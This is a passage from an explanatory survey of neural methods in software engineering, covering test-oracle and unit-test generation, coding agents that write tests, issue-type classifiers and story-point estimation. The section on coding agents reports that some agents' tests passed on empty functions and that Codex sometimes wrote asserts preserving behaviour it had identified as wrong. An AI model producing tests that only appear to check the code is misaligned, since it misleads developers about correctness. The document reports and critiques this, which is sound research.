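| TOGA | 64.4 | 110.7 | 29,099 |
| Reporting every exception | 44.4 | 73.5 | 9,416 |

The measure that matters to a developer is precision, the share of failing tests that reveal a bug. TOGA's was 0.38%, so a developer would have had to check more than 260 failing tests to find one that revealed a bug. Dinella and colleagues had reported a false positive rate of 25%, which sounds far more manageable, but that rate is the share of failures among tests that give the same result on the faulty and repaired programs. Most tests never touch the bug, so even a modest failure rate among them produces thousands of false alarms.

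### Asserts from large language models

Large language models write more varied asserts than TOGA's templates allow, but those asserts can check what the code does instead of what it should do. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, on 24 Java projects. The models mostly followed the program's actual behaviour, although meaningful names in the tests raised their accuracy by up to 15%. Newer models may detect more bugs, but they still need some evidence of what the developer intended.

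That evidence can come from outside the code. In the survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), about three quarters of the studies reviewed on this problem included the program under test in the prompt. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) instead gave language models only a plain-language description of what the software should do. The resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program.

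## AthenaTest: writing whole unit tests

AthenaTest writes a whole unit test, whereas ATLAS fills in only the last line of a test that a developer has otherwise finished. Michele Tufano and colleagues at Microsoft, some of whom had also built GPT-C, described AthenaTest in *Unit Test Case Generation with Transformers and Focal Context* (2020). They treated the task as translation, with a focal method as the input and a test for it as the output.

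Their training data comes with a small example, a calculator class. Slightly shortened, its method for addition is:

```java
public float add(float op1, float op2) {
    prevScreenValue = screenValue;
    screenValue = op1 + op2;
    return screenValue;
}
```

A suitable translation would be:

```java
@Test
public void testAdd() {
    Calculator c = new Calculator();
    assertEquals(5f, c.add(2f, 3f), 0f);
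}
```

The last number in the assert is the rounding error that the test tolerates. To write this test, a model has to create the right kind of object, choose inputs and work out the expected result. EvoSuite can do this by searching and running the code, but developers often find its tests hard to read and maintain. Tufano and colleagues hoped that a model trained on developers' tests would write more natural ones.

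### Matching 780,944 tests to methods

Translation needs pairs, and Java projects do not record which method a test is meant to check. Tufano, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Methods2Test*, describe how they inferred this for 91,385 open-source projects on GitHub. They relied on the naming habits of Java developers and applied their rules in order:

1. Developers usually keep tests in a folder structure that mirrors the program's. For a test class in `src/test/java`, the program looks in the matching folder under `src/main/java`.
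2. In that folder, it looks for a class with the same name minus "Test", so `CalculatorTest` leads to `Calculator`.
3. It does the same for the methods, so `testAdd` leads to `add`.
4. If no name matches, it lists the methods of `Calculator` that the test calls. If there is exactly one, it takes that method, and otherwise it discards the test.

Suppose a test called `screenShowsSum` calls `add` and then checks the result of `getScreenValue`. It fails both of AthenaTest's method rules and is excluded. ATLAS's rule would have paired it with `getScreenValue`, because the assert contains that call. The stricter rules avoid such mistakes, but they probably also exclude many tests of how several methods work together.

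The rules produced 887,646 pairs, and removing duplicates left 780,944. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 97 pairs by hand and found that 88 linked the test to the right method. If the whole corpus is like the sample, about 70,000 pairs link a test to the wrong method. Unlike the ATLAS data, the corpus keeps each project entirely within the training, validation or test set. Other researchers were still using the corpus years later, for example to train the assert generator in *AsserT5* (2025).

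### Pretraining on damaged text

Tufano and colleagues pretrained AthenaTest on unlabelled text before fine-tuning it on the 624,022 training pairs, because even that many pairs are few for a large transformer that has to learn Java, English names and testing at once.

AthenaTest uses the design of BART, a transformer with an encoder and a decoder. In pretraining, a program corrupts a piece of text and the network must restore the original. For example, the encoder might receive `screenValue = ____;` inside the `add` method, and the decoder would have to fill in `op1 + op2`. The method's name and its two parameters are the best clues, so the network learns to use them. As with next-token prediction, any file can supply training examples.

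The network first learned to repair English text and then Java code. Fine-tuning started from the resulting weights and changed only the data, so the encoder received a focal method and the decoder was trained to write the developer's test for it.

Pretraining lowered the validation loss by 25%. For example, a loss of 2 bits per token (a perplexity of 4) would fall to 1.5 bits (a perplexity of 2.8). The loss measures how well the network predicts developers' tests, so a lower loss does not guarantee that more of the tests it generates will run.

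### What the surrounding class adds

A test for `add` needs information that is not in the body of `add`. Tufano and colleagues therefore gave the model parts of the surrounding class, which they call the focal context. They added them one kind at a time:

| Added to the input | In the example | What the model can now write |
|---|---|---|
| Focal method only | `add` and its body | a call to `add` with two numbers, on an object of unknown type |
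| Class name | `Calculator` | a variable of the right type |
| Constructors | `Calculator()`, `Calculator(float value)` | `new Calculator()`, with valid arguments |
| Signatures of other public methods | `getScreenValue()`, `reset()` | a check that the screen shows 5 after the addition |
| Public fields | `screenValue`, `prevScreenValue` | a check that `add` saved the previous value |

The field names appear in the body of `add`, but only the list of public fields shows that a test may read them directly. The signatures give names and types without bodies, so the model has to infer what `reset` does from its name.

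Together, these additions lowered the validation loss by a further 11.1%. The input is cut off after 1,024 tokens. The researchers put what they considered most useful first, so a long class loses its fields before its constructors.

### Thirty attempts per method

The main experiment used five projects from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that Dinella and colleagues later used to test TOGA. AthenaTest wrote 30 candidate tests for each focal method, about 158,000 in all, which implies about 5,300 methods. This experiment and the measurements of focal context date from the paper's May 2021 revision.

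| Outcome | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | about 158,000 | 100% |
| Passed | 33,816 | 21% |
| Passed and ran the intended focal method | about 25,000 | 16% |

The other 79% did not parse, did not compile or failed when run. About a quarter of the passing tests never ran the method they were supposed to check. The paper's abstract reports 25,000 "passing test cases", but that figure refers to the last row.

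At least one of these 25,000 tests existed for 43.7% of the focal methods. This headline figure describes 30 attempts, whereas a single attempt succeeded 16% of the time on average. If every method were equally hard, 30 attempts at 16% would almost always include a success:

$$1 - (1 - 0.16)^{30} \approx 0.995$$

The real figure was less than half of that, so the successes must have been concentrated in some of the methods. The 43.7% is about 2,300 methods, which averaged 11 successful tests each out of 30. The remaining 3,000 had none. A method with even a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail 30 times in a row only 4% of the time, so the model probably had almost no chance on most of these 3,000. A developer who tried a few times without success would have had little reason to continue.

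The 43.7% also counts methods rather than lines. A method with ten branches counts as covered if a test runs one of them.

### GPT-3, EvoSuite and twelve developers

Tufano and colleagues compared AthenaTest with EvoSuite and with GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose language model from OpenAI. AthenaTest did better than GPT-3 and achieved coverage comparable to EvoSuite's. They tested only 18 methods, all from one class, so one method changes the share covered by more than five percentage points. The comparison cannot show whether AthenaTest would match EvoSuite on the other projects, where more than half of the methods had no successful test.

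Later summaries have blurred this difference. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models* (2023), for instance, mentions coverage similar to EvoSuite's as a finding of the experiment on five projects.

The researchers also asked 12 professional developers which tests they preferred, and they strongly favoured AthenaTest's for readability, ease of understanding and effectiveness. Even from a small group, this is good evidence that the tests are readable and easy to understand, because readers can judge those qualities directly. It is weaker evidence of effectiveness, because a developer can see that a test looks sensible but has to run it on faulty code to find out whether it detects bugs.

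### From coverage to bugs

A test can pass and run every line of a method without being able to reveal a mistake in it. Here are three asserts for `add`, with what happens if the programmer had typed a minus or a multiplication sign by mistake:

| Assert | Correct code | `op1 - op2` | `op1 * op2` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assertEquals(0f, c.add(0f, 0f), 0f)` | passes | passes | passes |
| `assertEquals(4f, c.add(2f, 2f), 0f)` | passes | fails | passes |
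| `assertEquals(5f, c.add(2f, 3f), 0f)` | passes | fails | fails |

All three would have counted equally among the 25,000. A test set's mutation score is the share of such artificial faults that it detects, or "kills". In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025), some test sets covered 100% of the code but had a mutation score of only 4%.

Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether AthenaTest finds faults. They generated the tests from the repaired versions of the Defects4J projects. Running the same tests on the faulty versions would have shown how many of the original bugs they could catch if those bugs returned.

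If the code under test has a bug, a passing test may assert the buggy behavior as correct, as tests generated by EvoSuite can. An evaluation that counts passing tests would count such a test as a success.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, trace the usual way of evaluating language models' tests back to AthenaTest, and before that to tools like EvoSuite. Of the evaluations they reviewed, only four measured how many real bugs the tests found, and only one gave the models faulty code. To examine what coverage reveals about bugs, they had 11 language models, some in two settings, write 101,123 tests for 318 methods from Defects4J, using both the faulty and the repaired version of each method.

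When the models worked from repaired code, those with higher average branch coverage (the share of possible condition outcomes that the tests reach) also found more bugs. The correlation across the 13 settings was 0.86, and it was just as high for the mutation score. Among groups of tests from the same model, however, the correlation between coverage and bugs found was typically below 0.2. Coverage could therefore help someone choose a model, but it was little help in deciding which of that model's tests to trust.

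When the models worked from faulty code, the correlation with coverage was weak in every comparison. A bug in a method called `equals` shows why. The method should treat two texts as equal if they contain the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types, but the faulty version returned false for "abc" in two different types. A model wrote `assertTrue` for this case when given the repaired code and `assertFalse` when given the faulty code, though both tests ran the relevant code.

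The 43.7% therefore supports the claim that AthenaTest could write runnable regression tests for some methods, but it is weak evidence that the model could find bugs. Later fine-tuned models scored higher than AthenaTest on the same measures. *Domain Adaptation for Code Model-based Unit Test Case Generation* (2023) reports that one of them, A3Test, wrote more correct tests and covered more methods, but that revealing bugs remained a challenge.

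### Diffblue Cover

Companies could already buy a test generator that did not use a language model. Diffblue Cover, made by Diffblue in Oxford, writes Java tests inside an editor or automatically whenever a team changes its code. According to Diffblue's *Uplift Java test coverage out of the box*, the program analyses the compiled classes, predicts a first version of a test, runs it and uses the result to improve the next version. The company calls this reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Such a program could call `add` with 2 and 3, observe the result 5 and write an assert that expects it.

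Diffblue advertises that 100% of Cover's tests compile and pass when it creates them, compared with AthenaTest's 21%. But a generator that runs the code can repair or drop tests that fail. Like EvoSuite, it can also record a wrong result as the expected one, so the 100% figure is not evidence that the existing code is free of bugs.

The company also claims that Cover writes a test every two seconds, "250x faster than a human", which assumes that a person needs more than eight minutes per test. Diffblue's *Announcing the next generation* describes Cover as 20 times more productive than coding assistants such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. All these figures come from Diffblue, and independent evaluations of Cover are hard to find.

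Diffblue now uses a language model, although it dismisses such models in its marketing as "stochastic guessing". Its Testing Agent, for Java and Python, plans the work, fixes build problems and checks the results, while Anthropic's Claude writes the tests. In Diffblue's *AI Testing Agents Benchmark Report v4* (2026), the agent averaged 80.7% line coverage, against 32.3% for a developer using Claude Code. "Test strength", presumably the share of faults detected in the code that the tests run, was 82% against 73%. Most of the agent's lead therefore came from testing more of the code, and the comparison depends on how long the developer was willing to continue. Diffblue's co-founder Peter Schrammel, quoted by City AM, recommends the agent for "writing regression tests at scale".

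### Prompted models and coding agents

By 2023 many researchers were using general language models to write tests instead of training models specifically for the task. An early study of Copilot, summarised in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models*, showed that context still mattered. The researchers removed tests from seven Python projects and had Copilot write replacements. 45% of the replacements passed when the project's other tests were present, but only 8% passed without them.

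The share of mutants that a model's tests kill depends on the code being tested and on the help the model receives. MutGen, the system in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, gives the model a list of the mutants its tests missed and prompts it for more tests. Its tests killed about 89% of the mutants in two collections of short programming exercises, more than EvoSuite's did. On Java libraries for natural language processing, however, *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (2026) found a median mutation score of 38% for a language model alone, 58% for EvoSuite and 63% for the two combined.

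Unlike AthenaTest, coding agents can run the tests they write and correct them. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones. They changed the names in the code to make it harder for the agents to recall the original tests. On average, each agent's tests killed more mutants than the projects' human-written tests.

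The agents' lead shrank as projects grew. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, which many companies would still consider small, Codex only matched the human tests, while Claude Code stayed well ahead. It did so partly by writing over seven times as many tests as the developers had. Its tests covered an average of 2.2 lines each, compared with 8.5 for the developers' tests and 11.6 for Codex's.

Pasternak and colleagues also replaced the functions with empty ones, and some of the agents' tests still passed, so those tests checked nothing. In 11% of 675 Codex runs, the final tests contained faulty expectations. Sometimes the agent had identified the program's behaviour as wrong but still wrote an assert that preserved it.

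Generated tests also often omit unusual inputs. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests that four language models had written for complex Java functions. About 20% did not run successfully. The rest used a missing value ("null") in only 35% of the cases where one was possible, and a negative number in 24%. They rarely checked the code that handles exceptions.

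*Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which compares tests in more than 200,000 open-source files, found that agents tested zero and null far more often than people did. This can be consistent with what Shi and colleagues found, since agents can do better than developers and still leave out most of the cases that Shi and colleagues looked for. The agents' tests were also flakier, meaning that they more often switched between passing and failing without any change to the code.

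Few studies count real bugs. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), language models received relevant parts of the project and wrote tests that detected 20 of 29 past Python bugs, while the existing human-written tests detected five. The comparison probably favours the models, because when developers' tests catch a bug early, the developers fix it before it reaches the project's history. A collection of past bugs therefore consists largely of those that the tests missed.

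In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to generate tests that would expose undiscovered bugs by failing on risky code changes before they went into use. In their most successful method, a language model uses the code and the description of the change to infer what the engineer was trying to do, then lists what could go wrong. The system builds a mutant of the old program for each risk and generates tests that pass on the old program and fail on the mutant. It then runs those tests on the new program.

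This method produced a failing test for 7.9% of the changes, compared with at most 3.6% when the model wrote tests for the old program without knowing about the change. A test may fail because the engineer meant to change the behaviour, so rules and additional language models filtered out likely false alarms, reducing the number of failures that people had to review by about 70%.

Becker and colleagues then asked engineers about 41 failures that remained after filtering. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious problems for users. About one failure in five was therefore useful, compared with one in more than 260 in TOGA's raw output. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

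## Sorting backlog items into bugs, features and user stories

The networks described so far wrote code. Others from the same period read the entries in a team's backlog and sorted them by type. A team whose software prints staff badges might have these three entries:

- "Badge printing crashes on an empty roster", a bug report
- "Add badges for visitors", a feature request
- "How do I print two badges per page?", a question

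Teams keep backlog items, often called issues, in a tracker such as Jira, Bugzilla or the one built into GitHub. In Jira and Bugzilla, the person who reports an issue chooses its type from a list. In open-source projects, that person is often a user of the software rather than a developer. On GitHub, developers attach labels to issues, but many issues never get one. *LabelMate* (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys of more than 10 million GitHub issues each, in which 46% and 55% of the issues had labels.

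A wrong label can delay a team's work. Herbold, Trautsch and Trautsch (2020), in *On the Feasibility of Automated Prediction of Bug and Non-Bug Issues*, give the example of a project that will not release a new version until it has fixed every major bug. A feature request filed as a bug may hold up the release. A wrong label can also send an issue to the wrong person.

### Word counts as the method to beat

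An issue classifier only has to assign a text one of a few labels, which is much simpler than writing an assert token by token, as ATLAS did. Methods that need little compute therefore work quite well, and a neural network is worth its extra compute only if it beats them.

Most of the cheap methods count words. A common scheme, TF-IDF, gives each word t in an issue d the weight

$$w_{t,d} = \text{tf}_{t,d}\cdot\log\frac{N}{\text{df}_t}$$

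Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the issue, N is the number of issues and df is the number of issues that contain the word. If "crash" occurs in 50 of 1,000 issues, each use has a weight of 3.0 (with natural logarithms). Each use of "the", which occurs in 900, has a weight of 0.1. A linear classifier, such as logistic regression or a support vector machine, then learns a number for each word, positive if the word suggests a bug and negative otherwise. It multiplies each number by the word's weight and adds up the results.

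A classifier that counts words ignores their order unless it also counts phrases. "Crash after adding warning" is a bug report and "Add warning after crash" is a feature request, but they contain the same words once "adding" is reduced to "add". An LSTM processes the words in order, so it can distinguish between the two.

The F1 score combines precision (here, the share of supposed bugs that are real) and recall (the share of real bugs found):

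$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A useless classifier can still have a decent F1 score. If half of all issues are bugs, a program that labels every issue as a bug has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67 for bugs. Its F1 for the other issues is 0, so the average of the two scores is only 0.33.

### An LSTM trained on 1.3 million titles

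In *A Bug or a Suggestion?*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2019) wanted a classifier that would work on several trackers, so they used only the title of each issue, which every tracker has, and ignored fields such as priority. Their data came from the Jira trackers of three organisations and from 23 GitHub projects selected for careful labelling. Projects use different words for the same issue type, so the researchers decided by hand which labels meant "bug" (such as "defect" and "crash") and which meant something else (such as "enhancement").

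The vocabulary consisted of the 20,000 most frequent words in the titles, and an "unknown" marker replaced the rest. Losing rare words does less harm here than in code completion, because a rare class name such as `JsonDecoder` is of little use in identifying an issue's type. `NullPointerException` is very useful, but it is frequent enough to stay in the vocabulary.

Zhu and colleagues then looked for wrong labels. A program turned each title into a vector of 128 numbers and found the 20 titles with the most similar vectors. If at least 16 of these neighbours had the opposite label, the program changed the issue's label. For example, if someone had filed "Upgrade to the latest version of Gson" as a bug and 17 of the 20 most similar titles were labelled non-bugs, the program would relabel it as a non-bug.

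To check this step, three postgraduate students examined 3,000 issues by hand. About 79% of the program's changes were right, but it found only 32% of the wrong labels. It changed 5.6% of all labels, or roughly 73,000, so about 15,000 changes probably replaced a correct label with a wrong one.

The classifier is an LSTM that reads the title in both directions. It uses attention, so an informative word like "crash" can count for more than the words around it.

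The researchers compared the network with three simpler classifiers. The F1 scores in the table are averages over bugs and non-bugs, weighted by how many there are of each:

| Tracker | Labelled issues | Bugs | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache (Jira) | 815,338 | 54% | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.853 |
| JBoss (Jira) | 329,552 | 49% | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.874 |
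| Spring (Jira) | 65,446 | 40% | 0.753 | 0.758 | 0.853 |
| GitHub | 85,833 | 45% | 0.700 | 0.711 | 0.813 |
| All | 1,296,169 | 52% | 0.720 | 0.745 | 0.856 |

The third baseline, which labels an issue by its nearest neighbours, scored 0.661 on the full data. For bugs alone, the network's precision was 84.2% and its recall was 87.5%, which gives an F1 of 0.858.

The network led by about ten points or more on every tracker, so its design does not depend on the habits of one organisation. But Zhu and colleagues did not train it on one tracker and test it on another, so these results don't show how well it would work on a tracker that was not in its training data.

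### Corrected labels in the test set

The program that corrected the training labels also corrected the test labels. It changed a label when the issue resembled a group of issues with the opposite label. A classifier trained on similar titles is likely to disagree with the original label in those same cases, so each change could turn an apparent error into a correct answer without any improvement in the network.

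The network's average F1 was 0.856 with label correction and 0.843 without it. Since the program changed 5.6% of the labels, an easier test could explain the whole 1.3-point gain. Zhu and colleagues could have settled this by scoring both versions on the 3,000 issues that the students had checked, but they used those issues only to evaluate the correction step.

The comparison with the simpler classifiers is safer, because even the uncorrected 0.843 is almost ten points above the support vector machine. A smaller flaw is that they used the test data to choose the final network from the three versions that did best on the validation data, which makes the reported score slightly too high.

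### Ticket Tagger

Ticket Tagger, a stronger lightweight competitor, was already available in 2019. *Predicting Issue Types on GitHub* (Kallis, Di Sorbo and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a free GitHub app that labels each new issue as a bug, an enhancement or a question. It uses fastText, a text classifier from Facebook's AI researchers. FastText builds a vector for each word from the short letter sequences in it, averages the vectors of all the words and applies a linear classifier. The model takes up less than 5 megabytes and runs on a server with 512 megabytes of memory.

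On 30,000 issues with equal numbers of each type, Ticket Tagger's F1 was 0.82 or 0.83 for every label, about 20 points above a decision tree. Kallis and colleagues then tested it on about 34,000 issues in their natural proportions, only 10% of them questions. F1 fell to 0.75 for bugs, 0.74 for enhancements and 0.48 for questions. When questions are rare, even a small share of bugs and enhancements mislabelled as questions can outnumber the correctly labelled ones, and more than half of the issues that Ticket Tagger labelled as questions were something else. Recall for questions also fell, from 87% to 53%, which rarity cannot explain, so the second set of issues must have been harder in other ways too.

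Zhu and colleagues did not compare their network with fastText, but Herbold and colleagues included fastText when they reran many published methods on issues whose labels other researchers had checked by hand. In one test, they trained the methods on 38 projects and tested them on five others. Ticket Tagger's fastText method had an average F1 of 0.68 for bugs, practically the same as the best system, their own variant of fastText. Labelling every issue as a bug scored 0.60. An LSTM that Qin and Sun had published in 2018 also scored 0.60, because it had learned to label every issue as a bug.

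Most of the other published methods did worse than labelling everything as a bug. Earlier studies had reported much better results, but usually on five projects or fewer, with training and test issues from the same project. Herbold and colleagues think the LSTM failed because the roughly 31,000 issues it was trained on were too few. Zhu's network had about 40 times as many, and its advantage may well depend on the extra data.

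### User stories from a German company

A user story describes a requirement from the user's point of view, usually in the form "As a [user], I want [feature], so that [reason]". In *Applying Machine Learning for Automatic User Story Categorization* (2020), Jurisch, Böhm and James-Schulz tried to classify stories from a large German company that was developing mobile apps in about 30 projects. They wanted to help developers find similar stories from earlier projects and reuse the code or screen designs.

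Each of 403 user stories was labelled by hand in three ways: by the kind of user, the function the user wants and the object it applies to. For "As a tablet user, I want to delete an error report", the labels would be a user of a particular device, deleting data, and error handling. A small neural network with three hidden layers took TF-IDF weights of words and phrases as input. It was trained on 330 stories and tested on the other 73.

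| Part of the story | Number of categories | Share of the largest category | Accuracy, naive Bayes | Accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 6 | 30% | 51% | 70% |
| Function | 9 | 29% | 41% | 47% |
| Object | 8 | 40% | 47% | 56% |

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that combines the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. The network was clearly better at identifying users, whom a story normally names in a few words at the start. Its lead on functions was about four stories out of 73. The network never recognised a story about creating, updating or deleting data, and it had few examples of such stories.

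Jurisch and colleagues highlight a best F1 of 0.9, which is for the easiest single category. The accuracies of 47% to 70% better indicate what a developer would experience.

Classifiers for a more general division of the backlog came only in 2022. They sorted items into user stories, foundational stories (infrastructure the user stories depend on) and spikes (research a team must do before it can plan other work). Researchers labelled 4,721 items by hand for the first classifier, a support vector machine, which classified 88% of them correctly. *Classification of Product Backlog Items in Agile Software Development* (Banujan and Ravikumar, 2022) reported 92.4% for an LSTM later that year.

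### Bug reports that do not describe bugs

All these scores measure agreement with labels that people chose, and those labels are often wrong. In 2013 Kim Herzig, Sascha Just and Andreas Zeller reread more than 7,000 issues from five Java projects. They found that 33.8% of the reports labelled as bugs were requests for something else, such as a new feature or better documentation. As a result, according to Herbold and colleagues' summary, 39% of the source files that researchers would have counted as defective had never had a bug.

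Herbold and colleagues had confirmed the pattern in earlier work on 38 other projects, where 43% of the 11,154 supposed bugs were not bugs. One was about a tag missing from the documentation. Only about 1% of the other issues were really bugs. Issues may be mislabelled as bugs partly because Bugzilla sets the type to "bug" by default and many people never change it.

Zhu and colleagues estimated that 10% to 15% of their labels were wrong. This is closer to Herzig's 34% than it looks, because Herzig's figure covers only bug reports. If 34% of the bug reports in Zhu's data were mislabelled and almost all the other labels were right, about 18% of all labels would be wrong. Zhu's estimate may also be lower because the three students counted a label as wrong only if they all agreed.

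Labels for planned work are no more reliable. In *Requirements Information in Backlog Items* (2024), van Can and Dalpiaz examined 1,636 items from fourteen projects, half of them open-source and half from the software company Mendix. They left out bug reports and checked whether each item stated a requirement, meaning something the software should do or a quality it should have. Items labelled as stories, epics (large groups of stories), features or suggestions should contain a requirement, and items labelled as tasks should not.

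On average, 39% of the items in the first group contained no requirement, while 24% of the tasks contained one. In one open-source project, tasks contained requirements more often than stories did. The labels are still somewhat informative, but van Can and Dalpiaz call the labelling largely inconsistent.

Carelessness is only part of the problem, because backlog items are also hard to classify. When the two researchers independently classified the requirements by type and level of detail, they agreed on 65% of the items at first and 71% later. In an average project, 45% of the items with a requirement contained more than one, so a single label could not fully describe them.

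### How wrong labels limit the score

Suppose that a test has 100 issues, each either a bug or not, and that 10 of the labels are wrong. Here is how three classifiers would score:

| Classifier | Really correct | Agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 90 |
| Makes 10 mistakes, unrelated to the wrong labels | 90 | 82 |
| Makes the same 10 mistakes as the people who chose the labels | 90 | 100 |

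The second classifier agrees with 81 of the 90 correct labels and with one of the 10 wrong labels, because it makes the same mistake on that item. The third classifier scores highest, although it is less accurate than the first.

How labeling errors in the training data affect a network depends on whether they follow a pattern. If people chose wrong labels at random, the network would still learn the correct ones, given enough examples. But if they regularly file complaints about documentation as bugs, the network will learn to do the same.

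Herbold and colleagues trained their classifier on more than 600,000 issues with unchecked labels and tested it on later issues with checked ones. It found over 90% of the real bugs, but only about 55% of the issues it labelled as bugs were bugs. Developers had similar results when they labelled issues themselves, and they also labelled too many as bugs. Training on fewer, hand-checked issues gave a similar F1 with higher precision and lower recall.

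The same reasoning casts doubt on the score of Zhu's network, which matched 85.6% of the test labels. The figures for the correction step imply that about 14% of the labels were wrong before it and 11% after it, so a perfect classifier would have matched only about 89%. If the remaining errors were random, the network's true accuracy would have to be about 95%, which is hard to believe for a program that reads only titles. The network had probably learned some of the reporters' mistakes, so its true accuracy may be lower than 85.6%.

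### Language models and small classifiers since 2025

Large language models can label an issue without training examples, but fine-tuned classifiers are still needed. *Applying Large Language Models to Issue Classification* (Aracena, Luster and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 issues from a public competition, drawn from five projects and split evenly between training and testing. The labels were bug, feature and question.

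| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.655 |
| Competition's baseline | 0.827 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0.828 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.857 |

The prompt specified a one-word answer and did not define the labels, so GPT-4o had no information about how each project distinguished bugs from questions. Fine-tuning provided that information. On a larger set of 30,000 issues, the much smaller GPT-4o mini came within half a point of GPT-4o and cost about $10 instead of $100. Aracena and colleagues cite a study by Colavito and others in which GPT-3.5 without training did almost as well as a small fine-tuned classifier, so the value of fine-tuning varies with the data.

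In *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026) compared models on a related task, rating bug severity on a four-level scale. On 2,000 reports from the Eclipse project, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had an average F1 of 0.526. CodeBERT, a transformer about a sixtieth of its size, scored 0.518 and was 27 times faster. That is too small a difference in F1 to show which classifies better. The best word-count classifier scored 0.489. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3 and a similar model scored 0.31 and 0.32, below all six word-count classifiers. Both were small models from 2024, so stronger ones might do better with only a prompt.

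The severity labels are also unreliable. Kanatov and colleagues cite a finding that about half of the duplicate reports in three large trackers had different severities, although they described the same problem.

Language models are more useful when a project needs many labels. The 30 GitHub projects that Johnston and colleagues studied used a median of 124 labels each, too many to collect good training examples for all of them. When the researchers had a small language model generate labels for 13,210 issues without a fixed list, it produced 8,020 different labels, most of which it used only once. LabelMate merges such suggestions into a list of 275. For each new issue, it gives the model only the labels of similar past issues. Its accuracy was 90%, but another language model graded the results, so this figure is not comparable with scores against human labels.

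Deciding whether an issue describes a real bug is still the hard part of sorting issues. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) tested six language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 428 hand-labelled issues from JavaScript projects. The models had to separate bugs in the project's own code from bugs that originated elsewhere, such as in a library it uses, and from issues that were not bugs. They could read the whole discussion of each issue, including the maintainers' comments, which a tool that labels new issues does not have.

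The best accuracy from a single prompt was 81.5%. Gupta and colleagues then read the models' explanations and found that the models often settled on an answer first or mishandled evidence against it. Asking whether the issue was a bug before asking where the bug came from raised the best accuracy to 82.7%. The models were up to 90.7% accurate at locating the source of a bug, but at most 87.1% accurate at deciding whether there was one.

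## Deep-SE: estimating the effort of backlog items

To decide how many backlog items they can finish in the next few weeks, many teams estimate each item's effort in story points, a relative unit. Deep-SE is a neural network that estimates an item's story points from its title and description. When it appeared in 2016, it seemed to beat every simple alternative, but a 2022 replication found that always guessing the project's median worked about as well.

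### Planning poker

Teams usually choose the numbers together, often by a method called planning poker. *User Story Estimation using Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning* (Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes the method step by step. Each developer has cards with numbers from a series such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and privately picks one for the item. Then everyone reveals their card at once. Suppose the item is "Add badges for visitors", and most of the team show a 3 but one developer shows a 13. That developer may know that the software cannot yet store people who are not on the staff. Once the developer explains this, the team votes again or agrees on a number.

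The discussion is useful but slow. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (Maha, Rahman and Roy, 2026) cites an estimate of 5 to 10 minutes per item, so a backlog of 50 items would take the whole team roughly four to eight hours.

Teams use story points to forecast how long a release will take. Choetkiertikul, Dam and colleagues (2016), in *A deep learning model for estimating story points*, give the example of a release that needs 100 points. A team with a velocity of 20 points every two weeks can expect to finish it in ten weeks, where velocity is the rate at which the team has been completing points.

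This calculation works whatever the size of a point, as long as the team is consistent. Suppose one team gives the visitor badges 3 points and completes 15 points in two weeks, while another gives the same item 8 points and completes 40. Both plan to spend a fifth of their two weeks on it. A model that learned from the first team would be badly wrong about the second, so an automatic estimator has to learn each team's own scale.

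### From a title to a number

Choetkiertikul and colleagues collected 23,313 items with story points from 16 open-source projects that used the Jira tracker. They left out items with zero, negative or more than 100 points. The scales varied widely between projects. In DuraCloud, the median was 1 point and the average 2.1, while in the teaching platform Moodle the median was 8 and the average 15.5.

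Their network, which they renamed Deep-SE in a 2019 journal version, has four parts. The first turns each word into an embedding of 50 numbers, which groups networking terms such as "tcp" and "soap" together. The second is an LSTM, which reads the title and then the description, taking word order into account. It produces a vector after every word, and the program averages these into one vector for the item.

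Many projects had only a few hundred items with story points, too few to learn what words mean. The researchers therefore pretrained the embeddings and the LSTM to predict the next word in about 50,000 issues, with or without story points, from each organisation's tracker.

The third part, a recurrent highway network, transforms the item's vector repeatedly so that the model can learn more complicated relationships between the text and the effort. Extra layers normally bring extra weights, which make it easier to memorise a small training set. Here all ten layers share the same weights, and a gate α controls how much each layer changes:

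$$h_{l+1} = \alpha_l \odot h_l + (1-\alpha_l)\odot \sigma(h_l)$$

With a gate of 0.9, a number in the vector keeps 90% of its old value and adds 10% of the transformed value σ(h). This lets information pass through many layers without getting lost. The last part is a linear regression, which multiplies the numbers in the final vector by learned weights and adds the results. The estimate can therefore be a value that isn't on a planning poker card, such as 3.6.

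### Mean absolute error and standardised accuracy

The main measure of an estimator is its mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between its estimates and the team's story points:

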